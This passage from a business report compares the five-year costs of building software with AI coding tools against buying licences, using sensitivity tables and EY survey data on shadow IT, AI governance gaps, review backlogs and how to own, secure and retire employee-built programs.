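| Licences | $480,000 | $0 |
| Development | $0 | $125,000 |
| Tokens for development | $0 | $5,000 |
| Maintenance | $0 | $250,000 |
| Hosting and security | $0 | $75,000 |
| Tokens to run the AI feature | $0 | $25,000 |
| Total | $480,000 | $480,000 |

The two options cost the same, so a change in any assumption tips the balance.

| Change | Buying | Building |
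|---|---|---|
| Token prices halve | $480,000 | $465,000 |
| Development takes half as long | $480,000 | $415,000 |
| The vendor raises its price 7% a year | $552,000 | $480,000 |
| Maintenance takes a tenth of an engineer's time | $480,000 | $355,000 |
| Maintenance takes two fifths of an engineer's time | $480,000 | $730,000 |
| 100 users | $240,000 | $467,500 |
| 400 users | $960,000 | $505,000 |

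Whether building costs less than buying depends mainly on maintenance and the number of users. Token costs hardly affect the result, and faster development, which 94% of leaders reported, reduces only the development cost, which was about a quarter of the total. AI would change the result much more if it also took over most of the maintenance. That is possible, since coding agents can also fix bugs, but someone still has to notice the bugs, check the fixes and answer to the tool's users.

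Token costs would matter if the AI feature were a full agent. If each use cost $1.20, as in EY's customer-service example, the agent would cost $3 million to run over five years. But each employee would then use about $250 of tokens a month, which no vendor could include in a $40 seat for long. The vendor would have to charge for use as well, so tokens would add to the cost of both building and buying.

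In this example, building compares worst with buying for small team tools, the kind companies build most often. A subscription at $40 per person per month costs a team of twenty $48,000 over five years. An engineer's day costs about $1,000, so spending five days building the tool and one day a month maintaining it costs $65,000 over the same period, before any hosting or tokens. With half a day of upkeep a month, the total falls to $35,000. Another half day a month would erase that saving, which suggests that companies build these tools mainly because they fit the work better.

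Paying for development at the start is also a risk. If a much better commercial product arrives after three years, which is within McKinsey's range, and the company switches to it, the company will have spent $340,000 on its own tool, compared with $288,000 for three years of licences.

### Shadow IT and governance

Of the leaders surveyed, 72% said their organisation faced challenges with in-house AI-built software that slowed progress, and only 8% reported no barriers. The top barriers were shadow IT, which is software that employees make or use without their IT department's approval (34%), compliance and governance (33%), cybersecurity (32%), and initial cost, a lack of in-house talent and the reliability of AI (31% each). The differences are too small to rank these barriers.

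Coding tools make shadow IT easier because an employee who can't program can now produce a working application alone. Many companies had already allowed something similar with AI agents. In autumn 2025, EY found that two thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy agents in some form, but only 60% of those had formal policies for the whole organisation, so about a quarter of all the companies allowed it without such policies.

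Companies with a formal AI policy can still lack control over their AI systems. EY (2026) announced in September that controls weren't keeping pace with the deployment of autonomous systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 98% had a formal AI governance policy. But 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems, and 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects. The 26% may be too low, because a company that has never found an unauthorised agent can't easily tell whether it has none or has missed them.

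In the spring survey, 93% of leaders wanted a proper governance framework for software that employees build with AI. Such a framework would have to cover cases like the following. An accounts clerk might use a coding tool to make a program that matches invoices with orders, and the whole department might rely on it within a few months.

First, someone has to own the program. If the clerk leaves and a supplier then changes its invoice layout, somebody must know that the fix is their job. The owner should also have a budget for the program's tokens, or their cost will be hidden in a general AI bill. On its results page, EY warns of companies using up quarterly budgets "duplicating software that no one will maintain", and reports signs of burnout in the teams that manage these tools. A searchable list of existing programs and their owners would help reduce the duplication.

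The company also has to decide what data the program can reach. If it runs under the clerk's own login, everyone who uses it may be able to see whatever the clerk can see, including bank details. This is an argument for extending bought software instead of replacing it. Desiree Motamedi of Salesforce says that the permissions and controls its customers have set up carry over to its new links with AI assistants. Salesforce has an interest in saying so, but a company that builds from scratch does have to recreate those controls and test them.

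Governance most often breaks down at review. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers in EY's September survey knew that their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. A slow review queue encourages this. If employees submit 40 programs a month and reviewers can check 25, the backlog reaches 180 after a year. If automatic checks are enough for the 60% of programs that touch no sensitive data and make no payments, only 16 a month, including the invoice program, need a human reviewer, and the queue disappears.

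Proper review seems worth the delay. Among organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, so it has reason to publicise that result. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, and senior executives may not. When EY asked top executives in 2025 to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

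Finally, the framework needs a way to retire programs. The company can give each one an end date and ask its owner to renew it, so that software nobody wants doesn't keep its access to company data. Before deleting the invoice program, the company would have to save any records that auditors might ask for. It could also switch the program off for a full billing cycle, in case another department depends on it without having told anyone.
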